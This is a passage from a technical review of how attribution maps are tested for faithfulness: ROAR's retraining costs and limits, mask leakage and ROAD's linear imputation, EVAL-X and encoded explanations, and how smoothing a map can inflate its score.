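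Hooker and colleagues treat a fall in the new network's accuracy as evidence about the original network. This is reasonable because if the original had ignored every removed pixel, it would make the same predictions on the masked images, and a new network could in principle learn to do the same. A fall therefore suggests that the original used at least some of what the mask removed, unless the new network trained less well. Averaging over five runs guards against an unlucky one, and the spread was small. For example, accuracy was 63.53 ± 0.13 when 90% of ImageNet pixels were removed at random.

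But this shows only that the removed region contains some pixels the original network used. It doesn't show that the network used most of the pixels there or that the map ranked them correctly. A program that outlined every bird without using the classifier would probably lower accuracy on Birdsnap a great deal. Its maps would be the same for a classifier that relied on beaks and for one that relied on wing patterns, so they couldn't be faithful to both.

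If accuracy doesn't fall, the removed features may have been irrelevant, in which case the map was wrong. They may also have contained information that this type of model can't use. Suppose the class depends on whether a feature is far from zero in either direction. A linear model can't use this, so removing the feature doesn't reduce the accuracy of either the original or the retrained model. Hooker and colleagues count this as ROAR working properly, because a map that ranked the feature highly would be wrong about the model.

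Redundant features are difficult for ROAR because accuracy can stay the same after removal even when the map is right. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limit and mention decision stumps, models that split the data on a single feature. Suppose features 1 and 2 are identical, eight other features are irrelevant, and the stump splits on feature 1. A faithful map gives feature 1 all the importance. The tester removes it and trains a new stump, which splits on feature 2 and is just as accurate. A map that ranked an irrelevant feature first would get the same result.

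Hooker and colleagues test several removal fractions partly because accuracy should fall once all the copies of the information are gone. That works if the map ranks the copies near the top. In the stump example, a faithful map gives feature 2 a score of zero, the same as the irrelevant features, so the tester may remove it last. Accuracy would then stay high until almost nothing remained, unless the tester computed a new map after each removal.

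The ROAR paper reports no case in practice where redundancy hid a good map. This is hard to verify, because a good map hidden by redundancy produces the same flat curve as a bad map. SmoothGrad-Squared's success shows that some sets of pixels are hard to replace, but the original network could still have relied on the scattered pixels that integrated gradients picks out, and the retrained network could have used neighbouring pixels instead. A poor ROAR result is therefore weaker evidence against a map than a good result is for it.

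ROAR also measures accuracy, while an attribution map explains a prediction. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) makes this distinction, which matters most when the prediction is wrong. The original network misclassified about 23% of the ImageNet test images. For those images, a faithful map should highlight the pixels that caused the error. Removing them could make the correct class easier to recognise, which would count against the method even though its map was faithful.

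### Objections from the reviewers

In the published reviews of the paper by Hooker and colleagues, reviewers raised several of these problems before the final version appeared. One reviewer asked what ROAR measures, given that people use attribution maps to find out how an existing model makes its decisions. The reviewer's example was a version of MNIST with extra patches in the corners that give away the label. If a classifier looks only at the corners, a faithful map highlights only the corners, and it scores poorly under ROAR because a retrained classifier can read the digits instead. A map that highlighted both the corners and the digits would score better despite being less faithful.

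Another reviewer asked whether any experiment separated the change in the distribution of images from the loss of information. The ImageNet demonstration partly does this for random removal, because it gives a lower limit on how much information is left. The same reviewer noted that the paper uses ROAR to evaluate attribution methods but doesn't really evaluate ROAR itself. The reviewer suggested training two networks that differ only in their random starting weights and checking whether a method picks the same top pixels for both. If it doesn't, a map made for one network may be of little use for understanding another, and ROAR depends on using maps in this way.

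The most critical reviewer complained that ROAR hardly distinguished between the methods other than the two winners, and that the paper didn't explain why. The signed rankings may be part of the reason. This reviewer also suspected that ROAR might favour coarse maps over detailed ones, and both this reviewer and the one who had proposed the two-network check asked for a test of Grad-CAM, whose maps are coarse. In the 2021 run on CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM was among the methods for which removing the top pixels clearly lowered accuracy. That fits the reviewer's suspicion, but Grad-CAM may also have found the pixels that mattered, and we can't tell from the accuracy curve alone which explanation is right.

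## What retraining costs, and which model it measures

ROAR is expensive because the tester has to train a new network for every combination of attribution method, removal fraction and dataset, and then repeat each training several times. The total is a simple product:

$$\text{trainings} = \text{methods} \times \text{fractions} \times \text{orders} \times \text{datasets} \times \text{runs}$$

The number of orders is 1 if the tester only removes the top-ranked pixels, and 2 if they also run the reverse test, which keeps those pixels. Hooker and colleagues used 18 attribution methods and variants, 5 removal fractions, both orders and 3 datasets, which gave 540 modified datasets. They trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 trainings. Each ImageNet training took 32,000 steps and each of the others took 20,000, which adds up to about 65 million steps.

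By the same calculation, testing one method on one dataset with removal only takes 5 × 5 = 25 trainings. The random control takes another 25, but the tester can reuse its results for every other method on the same dataset and architecture.

The random control is also the same in both orders, because keeping a random 10% of the pixels means removing a random 90%. Hooker and colleagues ran it both ways, so their results show how much an average over five runs can vary. On ImageNet, the paired averages differ by at most 0.08 percentage points. The largest difference on any dataset is 0.88 points, on Birdsnap with 90% of the pixels removed. Five runs are therefore enough to confirm a lead of tens of points, like SmoothGrad-Squared's, but a gap of less than a point may be noise.

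### Why the tester can't reuse a retrained network

Training one network on masked images and using it for the whole test would save a lot of computation, but that network may not suit every masking level. If it is trained with 10% of the pixels greyed out, its training images are nearly complete photographs, and an image with 90% greyed out is again out-of-distribution.

Reusing a network for another attribution method causes a similar problem, even at the same removal fraction. Integrated gradients tends to scatter the grey pixels, while Grad-CAM gathers them into a blob, so a network trained on one kind of mask may perform poorly on the other. The class information that Rong and colleagues found in the shapes of masks may also differ between methods.

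A compromise is to train a single network on randomly masked images. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes a variant of ROAR called Eval-X, which masks pixels with 50% probability during training. This avoids retraining for every method, but the network is trained only on scattered masks, so a solid grey block may still be unfamiliar to it.

### Attribution maps for the training images

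Retraining also requires attribution maps for all the training images, whereas a test that keeps the model fixed needs them only for the test images. ImageNet has 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 test images, so retraining multiplies the number of maps by almost 27.

One method that Hooker and colleagues tested applies SmoothGrad to integrated gradients. It computes 25 gradients for each of 15 noisy copies of an image, or 375 gradients per map, so the ImageNet training set needs about 480 million. Each gradient requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, so producing the maps takes roughly as much computation as training for 375 passes through the dataset. The tester has to produce them only once, because every removal fraction and every repeat uses the same maps. RISE runs ResNet50 8,000 times per photograph, so it would need more than 10 billion runs for the training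 set.

Making the maps can take longer than the training. In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) tested text classifiers with a version of ROAR that recomputes the maps after each removal. For the language model RoBERTa on a dataset of film reviews, they report 8 minutes for the random control, 10 minutes for the gradient, and 2 hours and 10 minutes for integrated gradients. The random control needs no maps, so the maps account for about 94% of the time for integrated gradients. The share is this high partly because they fine-tuned RoBERTa for three passes through the data instead of training it from scratch.

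### Measured times on CIFAR-10

Rong and colleagues timed the evaluation of one method, integrated gradients, on CIFAR-10 with a single graphics card. They filled in the masked pixels in two ways: with a fixed value, as in ROAR, and with values estimated from neighbouring pixels plus a little noise. Their own test, ROAD, uses the estimated values and doesn't retrain the model.

| Replacement | With retraining | Without retraining |
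|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | 3,903 seconds (ROAR) | 18.0 seconds |
| Estimated from neighbouring pixels | 4,686 seconds | 33.3 seconds (ROAD) |

With the fixed value, retraining made the test take about 217 times as long. The paper gives ROAD's time as 0.9% of ROAR's in its table and 0.7% in its text. Dividing 33.3 by 3,903 gives the table's figure. The text's figure may come from dividing by 4,686 instead, the time for retraining with ROAD's own replacement.

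These times probably leave out computing the maps. Rong and colleagues used seven removal fractions and trained each network for 40 passes through the 50,000 training images. If 3,903 seconds covers one training at each fraction, the card processed about 3,600 images a second. At that speed, integrated gradients with 25 steps would take about 70 seconds for the 10,000 test images and about 420 seconds for the training and test images combined. If we add these times, retraining makes the test about 50 times as long instead of 217. Skipping retraining still saves a lot of time, but for methods with slow maps, it saves a smaller share of the total than we would estimate from the published times.

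Sarpong and Commey consider ROAR one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness, but note that researchers have applied it at small scale because it requires retraining. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* cites the same reason for running ROAR only on CIFAR-10. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) also uses CIFAR-10 for its ROAR test.

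Retraining is much easier with small tables of data. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) runs ROAR on two datasets, one with 45,222 rows and 104 features and the other with 30,000 rows and 23 features. Even at that size, LIME was slow enough that the researchers computed its maps for only 500 training rows. They also averaged each method's scores over the rows and removed the same features from every row, so their test evaluates one overall ranking of features, not the maps for individual predictions.

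Small tests are an unreliable basis for choosing an attribution method for a larger model. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) compared methods on eight datasets and found that results on one don't necessarily hold on another.

### The retrained network is not the one in question

Faster hardware would make ROAR cheaper, but the test would still measure a different network from the one that produced the maps. Write $\theta$ for the weights of the original network, $x_t$ for an image with the top-ranked share $t$ of its pixels masked, and $\theta_t$ for the weights after retraining on such images. The two kinds of test measure these accuracies:

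$$\text{without retraining: } P\big(f(x_t;\theta) = y\big) \qquad\qquad \text{ROAR: } P\big(f(x_t;\theta_t) = y\big)$$

ROAR uses the original network only to produce the maps that decide which pixels to mask. Any other network whose maps led to the same masks would get the same score, even if it relied on different pixels.

Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their comparison for this reason. They argue that ROAR can test only attributions that describe which features of the data are informative, not those that describe what a particular model uses. *GANMEX* (2020) likewise treats a ROAR score as a sign of how well a method finds the key features of a dataset. Madsen, Meade and colleagues accept that their own test evaluates an architecture rather than a specific trained model. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar later object, in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023), that retraining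 makes it impossible to comment on the deployed model. They instead fine-tune the model once on masked text before explaining it.

A small example shows how far the two measurements can differ. Suppose there are two equally common classes. Feature 1 indicates the right class 90% of the time, and feature 2 80% of the time. The deployed model uses only feature 2, perhaps because it was easier to learn, so its accuracy is 80%. A faithful attribution map therefore ranks feature 2 first.

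| Map | Feature removed first | Accuracy of the deployed model | Accuracy of a retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Feature 2 | 50% | 90% |
| Unfaithful | Feature 1 | 80% | 80% |

The faithful map scores better without retraining, because removing feature 2 reduces the deployed model's accuracy to chance. Retraining puts the unfaithful map ahead, because a new model trained without feature 2 has to learn feature 1, which raises accuracy above its level before the removal.

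*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) traces such results to informative features that the original model never learned to use.

Hooker and colleagues suggest that, before retraining a model that explicitly selects its features, the tester should mask the features the model is known to ignore. In the example, if the tester masks feature 1 from the start, removing feature 2 lowers the retrained accuracy to 50%, as it should. This precaution works for a linear model, where an ignored feature has a weight of zero. In a deep network, the tester would need a faithful attribution map to identify the pixels the network ignores, but the test is supposed to establish whether the map is faithful.

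The objection matters less to someone who only wants to find the informative parts of a dataset, because ROAR's result is directly relevant to that goal.

### What a fall below the random control is worth

Hooker and colleagues reply that a fall in accuracy is still informative, especially in comparison with random removal. Suppose the new network does about as well on the masked images as any network of its type could. The original network then can't do much better on them:

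$$P\big(f(x_t;\theta) = y\big) \lesssim P\big(f(x_t;\theta_t) = y\big)$$

If accuracy is still 30 points below its original level after retraining, the original network must lose at least about 30 points on the same masked images, and those 30 points aren't due to the unfamiliar grey pixels.

The inequality is not useful when accuracy stays high, because the original network could still do much worse than the new one. Madsen, Meade and colleagues therefore treat an ordinary ROAR result clearly below the random control as evidence of some faithfulness, and any other result as inconclusive. In the two-feature example, a tester following this rule would call the faithful map's result inconclusive, which is better than calling the map wrong.

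But a ranking can fall below the random control without using any information about the model. On CUB-200, a dataset of bird photographs, Song and colleagues compared removing randomly scattered pixels with removing one randomly placed rectangle of the same area. With half of each image removed, the retrained networks reached 71% accuracy for the scattered pixels and 28% for the rectangle. With 10% removed, the figures were 76% and 66%.

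The original network probably did use pixels inside those rectangles, so this result is compatible with the inequality. But it makes a low score weaker evidence of a good attribution method, because a solid mask can lower the score a lot wherever it is placed. For a method that highlights solid regions, randomly placed regions of similar size and shape would be a fairer control than scattered pixels.

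### Adjusting only the last layer

Cai and colleagues try to reduce the computation and stay closer to the original network by freezing its hidden layers and adjusting only the last layer, which turns the hidden activity into class scores. With 10% of the training images and 10% of the usual number of passes through them, their method is about 100 times as fast as full retraining. It also needs maps for only a tenth of the training images. The new last layer can't use a feature that the hidden layers don't respond to.

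They mostly keep the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them, so higher accuracy is better. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 when they kept the top 10%.

| Ranking | Full retraining (%) | Fine-tuning all layers (%) | Adjusting only the last layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.34 | 42.17 | 19.12 |
| Gradient | 72.58 | 46.35 | 19.81 |
| SmoothGrad | 83.45 | 62.52 | 23.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 83.86 | 69.99 | 31.57 |

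The order is the same in every column, so the fastest version would lead to the same choice of method here. But its accuracies are low for a dataset where guessing gives 10%. The frozen layers can't adapt to the masked pixels, so part of the original problem with unfamiliar inputs returns. Cai and colleagues also tried removing the 90% of pixels with the largest scores, ignoring their signs, and adjusting only the last layer. All four rankings then gave accuracies between 19% and 21%, so the test didn't separate any of the methods from random removal at this removal fraction.

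Cai and colleagues had theoretical reasons to expect integrated gradients to rank first, and they take that result as support for their tests. The support is weak because they filled the masked pixels with the method's own reference value, which can favour a method in a masking test. Even with this match, integrated gradients did about as well as random removal on ImageNet with a vision transformer, whether they kept or removed the top-ranked pixels.

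## ROAD: when the shape of the mask gives away the class

When a tester retrains a network on masked images, the network can learn from the position of the holes as well as from the remaining pixels. Suppose every photograph shows an object on a plain background, and the two classes are "object on the left" and "object on the right". A good attribution map ranks the object's pixels first. The tester replaces those pixels with grey in all the training and test images, which leaves a grey hole where the object was. The retrained network can classify each image by the side the hole is on. Its accuracy doesn't fall, so the good map gets the worst possible ROAR score.

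Rong and colleagues use an example like this to explain mask leakage, which is information about the class carried by the shape or position of the removed region. The retrained butterfly classifier could still use antennae and leaves, but here the remaining pixels contain no information about the class, so all of it comes from the mask applied during the test.

Mask leakage can also make a useless map look good. Suppose the tester removes the lowest-ranked pixels first, so that high accuracy counts in the map's favour. A map could rank the pixels so that they are removed from the top of the image downwards for one class and from the bottom upwards for the other. The retrained network would learn to infer the class from where pixels are missing and classify every image correctly, although the ranking has nothing to do with which pixels matter.

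### Separating the pixels from the mask

Rong and colleagues use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If two classes are equally common, an image that identifies the class with certainty provides 1 bit of information about it, and an image unrelated to the class provides 0 bits. More information generally allows higher accuracy, but the amount of information doesn't determine the exact accuracy. With half a bit about two equally common classes, the best possible classifier can have an accuracy anywhere from 75% to 89%.

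Write $C$ for the class, $M$ for the mask (the record of which pixels the tester removed) and $x'$ for the image after the tester has filled the holes. The information that a retrained network can use is then

$$\underbrace{I(x';C)}_{\text{outcome}} = \underbrace{I(x';C \mid M)}_{\text{feature information}} + \underbrace{I(M;C)}_{\text{mask information}} - \underbrace{I(M;C \mid x')}_{\text{mitigating term}}$$

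Feature information is the information the filled image adds about the class when the mask is already known. Mask information is the information about the class in the mask alone. The mitigating term is the information the mask would add about the class when the filled image is already known.

In the left-or-right example, the mask always provides 1 bit, and the remaining background adds nothing to it. The outcome depends on how the tester fills the hole:

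| Replacement | Outcome | Feature information | Mask information | Mitigating term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Background that matches perfectly | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A grey fill leaves the hole visible, so the mask adds no information to the filled image and the mitigating term is zero. The full bit of mask information then goes into the outcome. If the fill is perfect, nobody can find the hole, and someone who had only the filled image would learn the class by being given the mask. The mitigating term is then 1 bit, which cancels the leak.

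The same reasoning applies to any fixed replacement value that rarely occurs in the original pixels. A network can recover the mask by detecting that value, so the mitigating term is close to zero whatever the attribution method.

### Classifying images from their masks alone

To find out how much real masks reveal about the class, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where it reached 84.5% test accuracy. They computed maps with integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, each in four versions: plain, SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. For each map, they marked the pixels a tester would remove in a grid of zeros and ones. They then trained new ResNet-18s on these grids, without any pixel values.

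With the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients, the masks alone gave an accuracy of almost 80%, compared with 10% for guessing and only a few points below the result for full images. The masks may trace the outlines of objects, or they may reflect the original network's prediction, since an attribution map explains a particular class. The accuracy doesn't show which explanation is right, but a retrained network could use the pattern in either case.

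Rong and colleagues also trained a small network with three convolutional layers to find the mask in a filled image by labeling each pixel as original or replaced. When the replacement was the dataset mean, the network made almost no errors, which suggests that the mitigating term was negligible.

The ROAD paper concludes that pixel values play little part in the usual evaluation, but the mask-only result doesn't establish this, because a mask can be highly informative even when the remaining pixels would be enough to identify the class. Suppose the background in the left-or-right example contains an arrow pointing to the object, and the map leaves the arrow in place. The remaining pixels then reveal the class without the mask. Feature information is still zero by the definition above, because someone who knows the mask learns nothing more about the class from the arrow.

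Their accuracy figures suggest that this overlap is large. When they removed the half of the pixels ranked highest by the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients and retrained, accuracy was 75.0% with the fixed value and 67.5% with a replacement that hides the mask much better. Most of the accuracy remained with the better replacement, though some mask information may still have been available.

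In the experiments by Hooker and colleagues, SmoothGrad's lowest-ranked pixels gave such high accuracy on Birdsnap probably because the signed rankings left informative pixels in the images. Leakage through the pattern of grey may also have helped.

### Filling a hole from the pixels around it

Rong and colleagues reduce mask leakage by making the removed pixels hard to find. Their method, noisy linear imputation, replaces each missing pixel with a weighted mean of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours (above, below, left and right) each get a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones each get 1/12, so the weights add up to 1:

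$$x_{i,j} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{\text{direct}} x + \frac{1}{12}\sum_{\text{diagonal}} x$$

This works because nearby pixels tend to be similar. On CIFAR-10, the correlation is 0.89 between direct neighbours and 0.82 between diagonal ones.

Take a vertical edge in a greyscale image, with a brightness of 60 everywhere to its left and 120 everywhere to its right. The tester removes one pixel just left of the edge. Three of its direct neighbours are 60 and the other is 120, while two of its diagonal neighbours are 60 and two are 120. The replacement is

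$$\frac{60+60+60+120}{6} + \frac{60+60+120+120}{12} = 50 + 30 = 80$$

If the tester also removes the pixel just across the edge, each missing value depends on the other. Call the left one $a$ and the right one $b$:

$$a = \frac{180+b}{6} + 30, \qquad b = \frac{360+a}{6} + 30$$

Solving the two equations together gives $a \approx 77$ and $b \approx 103$, so the sharp step from 60 to 120 becomes a gradual rise. A larger hole needs one equation for every missing pixel, but each equation involves at most nine pixels, so a computer can solve the whole system quickly. The method then adds a little random noise, because a network could otherwise learn to recognise filled pixels by their exact relation to their neighbours.

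The fill uses only the remaining pixels, the mask and random noise. Unlike a generative model, it can't add outside information about what usually appears in such a photograph. But it may still extend existing evidence into the hole. If the tester removes part of a snowy background, for example, the fill will probably be a white smudge.

The small network was much worse at identifying pixels filled in this way, though it could still find some. But the test used randomly chosen pixels, which are easy to disguise because they usually have several original neighbours. In the middle of a large hole, every neighbour is also filled, so the result is a smooth area with a little noise, which a network could probably recognise in a detailed photograph. Grad-CAM and other methods that highlight solid regions produce such holes, and Rong and colleagues didn't include any of these methods in the experiment.

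### How well the rankings agree

Mask leakage can explain why the two removal orders disagree after retraining. It raises accuracy in both orders, which lowers a map's score when the tester removes the most relevant pixels first and raises it when the least relevant go first. The SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients fits this pattern. With a fixed replacement value, it ranked last of the four versions of integrated gradients in one order and first in the other. With noisy linear imputation, it ranked first in both orders, followed by plain integrated gradients, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad.

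On ImageNet, by contrast, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than ordinary SmoothGrad under ROAR. The two experiments used different networks, images and replacements, so we can't attribute the reversal to leakage alone. But the reversal makes the ImageNet ranking a poor guide to the ranking on another dataset.

Rong and colleagues ranked all eight methods at each removal fraction and calculated the rank correlation between versions of the test. They repeated the experiment on the larger photographs of Food-101 with a ResNet-50, training more than 1,000 networks.

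| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10, fixed value | CIFAR-10, linear fill | Food-101, fixed value | Food-101, linear fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two removal orders, both with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| The two removal orders, both without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

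With the new fill, retraining was largely unnecessary for ranking these methods on both datasets. Rong and colleagues therefore combine the fill with the original network in ROAD (Remove and Debias), which takes far less time than ROAR. However, ROAD's rankings differ from ROAR's. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, the correlation between the two was 0.66 on CIFAR-10 and 0.61 on Food-101. ROAD agrees much better with a version of ROAR that uses the same linear fill.

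The agreement between removal orders is less secure. Without retraining, it rose on CIFAR-10 but disappeared on Food-101, where the fixed value had produced more agreement. Rong and colleagues point out that accuracy curves on Food-101 often lie close together, so small differences can change the ranking. This explanation is reasonable, but it also means ROAD can't reliably order these methods on larger photographs.

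Leakage can't be the whole reason for the original disagreement either. On CIFAR-10 with a fixed fill value, the two removal orders were just as unrelated without retraining as with it, and a network that has never been trained on masked images can't have learned to link mask shapes to classes. In that case, the linear fill probably helps by making the masked images more like the ones the network was trained on.

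An experiment in the paper's appendix also suggests that leakage didn't cause most of the disagreement. Rong and colleagues filled the holes with a generative adversarial network, a model trained to produce content that a second network can't distinguish from real data. This fill was the hardest to detect, so it should have given the most consistent rankings if leakage were the main cause. But the correlation between removal orders on CIFAR-10 was only 0.32 with retraining and −0.07 without it. The generated content may have caused problems of its own, such as new markings on a dog's coat, and its quality was poor when most of the image was missing.

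### Agreement between tests and the correct ranking

Two tests can agree because they share an error. Tomsett and colleagues, for example, found a stable ranking that put an edge detector near the top. The removal orders may also disagree for a good reason, as deletion and insertion did in the four-feature OR model. Rong and colleagues accept that perfect agreement might not be desirable, since one method may be particularly good at identifying irrelevant pixels.

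The choice of methods further limits the evidence. The eight methods are two gradient methods, each used alone and with the same three ways of averaging noisy copies. Grad-CAM, LIME, occlusion and RISE are not included. The reported uncertainty of about 0.01 covers repeated runs with these eight methods, so it doesn't measure how much the correlations would change with others. The correlation between two unrelated rankings of eight items has a standard deviation of about 0.38, so a value of 0.61 is weaker evidence than it looks. Using several removal fractions helps only a little, because the rankings at neighbouring fractions are likely to be similar.

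*H-Sets* (2026) reports ROAD results only for removing the most relevant pixels first, on the grounds that removing the least relevant first gives the same results. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* used ROAD to compare ten methods on ImageNet, and its published scores suggest otherwise. The rank correlations between the two orders, calculated from those scores, are 0.31 for ResNet-18, 0.45 for VGG16 and 0.54 for InceptionV3. The same two methods took the top two places in both orders on all three networks, but the rest of the ranking changed considerably. The paper calls its method of replacing pixels a "fixed imputer" but also mentions the imputer's noise, so it isn't clear that it used the linear fill.

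A better check on ROAD is to compare its scores with a known answer. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) placed filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from *Where's Waldo?*. They took the backgrounds for all six classes from the same set, so only the shape could reveal the class. Four networks reached about 99% accuracy. The researchers then ran ten attribution methods and measured how closely each map matched the pixels of the shape.

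ROAD scores followed this measure of quality better than average drop did. Average drop gives a perfect result to a map that rates every pixel as high as possible, because such a map leaves the image unchanged. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, ROAD also gave low scores to random maps and nearly uniform maps. This is better evidence for ROAD than agreement between removal orders, because the comparison doesn't depend on another masking test.

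Treating the shape's pixels as the known answer assumes that the networks relied on exactly those pixels. High accuracy shows that the networks used the shapes, but they may not have used every pixel. A corner could be enough to rule out a circle, and the inside of an empty square distinguishes it from a filled one. A faithful map might then match the shape's pixels poorly.

Domeniconi and colleagues also point out that ROAD uses only the order of the pixels. When they raised every score in one map to the power of 1/8, the highlighted area looked much broader, but the order didn't change, so the ROAD score stayed at 0.71. Their measure, ARCC, which combines ROAD with two others, fell from 0.83 to 0.63. One of the added measures gives higher scores to maps that highlight less of the image. Such maps are easier to read, but they aren't more faithful if the network relies on a large area.

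### EVAL-X and explanations that encode the answer

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found more extreme mask leakage a year before ROAD. They studied methods that train two networks together. A selector chooses a few features of each input, and a predictor tries to classify the input from those features alone. One such method, L2X, reached 96.0% accuracy on handwritten digits when its selector could choose only one pixel.

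One pixel can't contain enough information to distinguish ten digits. But the selector receives the whole image, so it can recognise the digit and choose a different pixel position for each one. The predictor learns which position stands for which digit and can predict the digit from the position alone. Jethani and colleagues proved that one feature is enough for such a code whenever the input determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes. ROAR can't detect the problem, because the retrained network can learn the same code.

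EVAL-X uses a single classifier trained on random masks. These masks don't depend on the image, so the classifier can't learn to predict the class from the position of the holes. The tester then gives this classifier the features that an explanation selected.

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

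INVASE also trains its selector and predictor together. REAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues designed, trains its predictor on random masks, much as EVAL-X is trained, so some of REAL-X's advantage was to be expected. In another experiment, on two-class chest X-rays, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% under EVAL-X.

The figure for L2X is convincing evidence of a code but less useful as a measurement. A digit image has 784 pixels, and masking each one with a probability of 50% nearly always leaves between 350 and 434 visible. An image with a single visible pixel is far outside this range, so the classifier may do badly partly because the input is unfamiliar. In an appendix, Jethani and colleagues compared EVAL-X with classifiers trained separately for each set of features and got similar results, but a photograph has too many possible sets of pixels to train a classifier for each.

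*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives a general definition in which an explanation encodes the answer if the choice of features still provides information about the class after their values are known. This can happen without any deliberate code. For example, a blood test for heart damage may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts a patient's survival. An explanation that selects only the better image then leaves out the test result that made it relevant.

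They reduce this to three random bits, $a$, $b$ and $c$. If $c$ is 1, the label equals $a$ 90% of the time, and if $c$ is 0, it equals $b$ 90% of the time. The explanation selects $a$ in the first case and $b$ in the second, but never $c$. When the tester removes the selected bit, the other two give no information about the label. A retrained model can do no better than chance, so ROAR gives this incomplete explanation the best possible score.

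EVAL-X does better in one respect, because Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes the answer. The guarantee is of limited use when the explanation must be short. If it may select only one bit, always selecting $a$ gives an accuracy of 70%, and always selecting $c$ gives 50%. Using $c$ to choose between $a$ and $b$ gives 90%, so the explanation that scores best uses $c$ but hides it.

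Puli and colleagues propose another score, STRIPE-X, and prove that it ranks every explanation that doesn't encode the answer above every one that does. In the example, an explanation that always selects $c$ would therefore score higher than the one that chooses between $a$ and $b$, even though $c$ alone predicts the label no better than chance. This ranking makes sense only if encoding the answer disqualifies an explanation.

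EVAL-X also measures whether the selected features predict the label, which doesn't show that the original model used them. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) built explanations of film reviews using nothing from the model except its predicted labels. With ten words per review, these explanations reached 83.7% accuracy under EVAL-X.

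## Blurring an attribution map can improve its score

Smoothing an attribution map before ranking its pixels often improves its ROAR score. The smoothing uses only the map, so it adds no information about the model. Song and colleagues, who first posted this result in 2023 and revised it for an ICML workshop in 2026, conclude that a better ROAR score is weak evidence of a better map. This problem is separate from mask leakage, which makes a map look worse when the tester removes the most relevant pixels first. Smoothing usually makes the map look better.

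### Processing a map can't add information about the model

The argument uses a standard theorem called the data processing inequality. Write $X$ for the image, $E$ for the attribution method applied to a particular model, $A$ for the resulting map and $\tilde{A}$ for a new map computed from $A$ alone. Then

$$I(E;\tilde{A}\mid X) \le I(E;A\mid X)$$

For a given image, the processed map can't contain more information about the method and the model than the original map, so any improvement in its ROAR score must have another cause.

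An example with two features shows how this can happen. Suppose a label is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Feature 1 always equals the label, and feature 2 equals it 80% of the time. The tester is equally likely to be testing a model that uses only feature 1 or one that uses only feature 2. A faithful map ranks the feature that the model uses first, so it identifies the model. A constant map ranks feature 1 first for both models, so it carries no information about which one is being tested. The table gives the accuracy after the tester removes the top-ranked feature and retrains. Lower accuracy means a better score for the map.

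| Map | Model uses feature 1 | Model uses feature 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Constant | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The constant map wins because feature 1 is harder to replace, which is a fact about the data and holds for both models. Smoothing an image map also uses a fact about the data, that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

### Why one large hole does more damage than many small ones

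When Song and colleagues removed either randomly scattered pixels or one randomly placed rectangle from CUB-200's bird photographs, the gap in accuracy after retraining widened as they removed more:

| Removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 75.56% | 72.69% | 70.99% | 67.72% | 61.95% |
| One rectangle | 65.86% | 43.84% | 28.15% | 17.05% | 5.33% |

A rectangle covering a tenth of the photograph lowers accuracy more than removing 70% of the pixels at random.

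The retrained network can use neighbouring pixels to make up for scattered missing ones. If the tester removes half the pixels at random, 99.6% of the missing pixels away from the image's border still have a visible pixel among their eight neighbours. If the tester instead removes a square covering half of a 224 by 224 photograph, at most 2.5% of the missing pixels touch a visible one, and the network has no nearby pixels from which to infer the middle of the square.

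However, the comparison exaggerates the effect of solidity when much of the picture is removed. A rectangle that covers half of a picture must be at least half as wide and half as tall as the picture, so it always covers the centre, where photographers tend to put the bird. A rectangle that covers 10% can miss the centre, and at that size the difference is about 10 points instead of 43.

Smoothing turns scattered masks into more solid ones. Suppose a row of nine pixels has the scores 0, 0, 9, 0, 0, 5, 6, 4, 0, and the tester removes the top three. With the original map, those are pixels 3, 6 and 7. If we first replace each score with the average of itself and its neighbours, they are pixels 6, 7 and 8. If we use the maximum instead of the average, they are pixels 2, 3 and 4. Averaging leaves the pixel that originally had the highest score out of the mask, while taking the maximum keeps it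 in the mask and adds two pixels that had scores of zero. Both produce an unbroken gap, which is harder for a retrained network to fill in.

### Smoothing maps on three datasets

In the main experiment, Song and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers in street photographs, and ResNet-50s on CUB-200. They removed 10%, 30% or 50% of the pixels and averaged five runs. The attribution methods included the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, VarGrad and Grad-CAM, mostly with squared scores.

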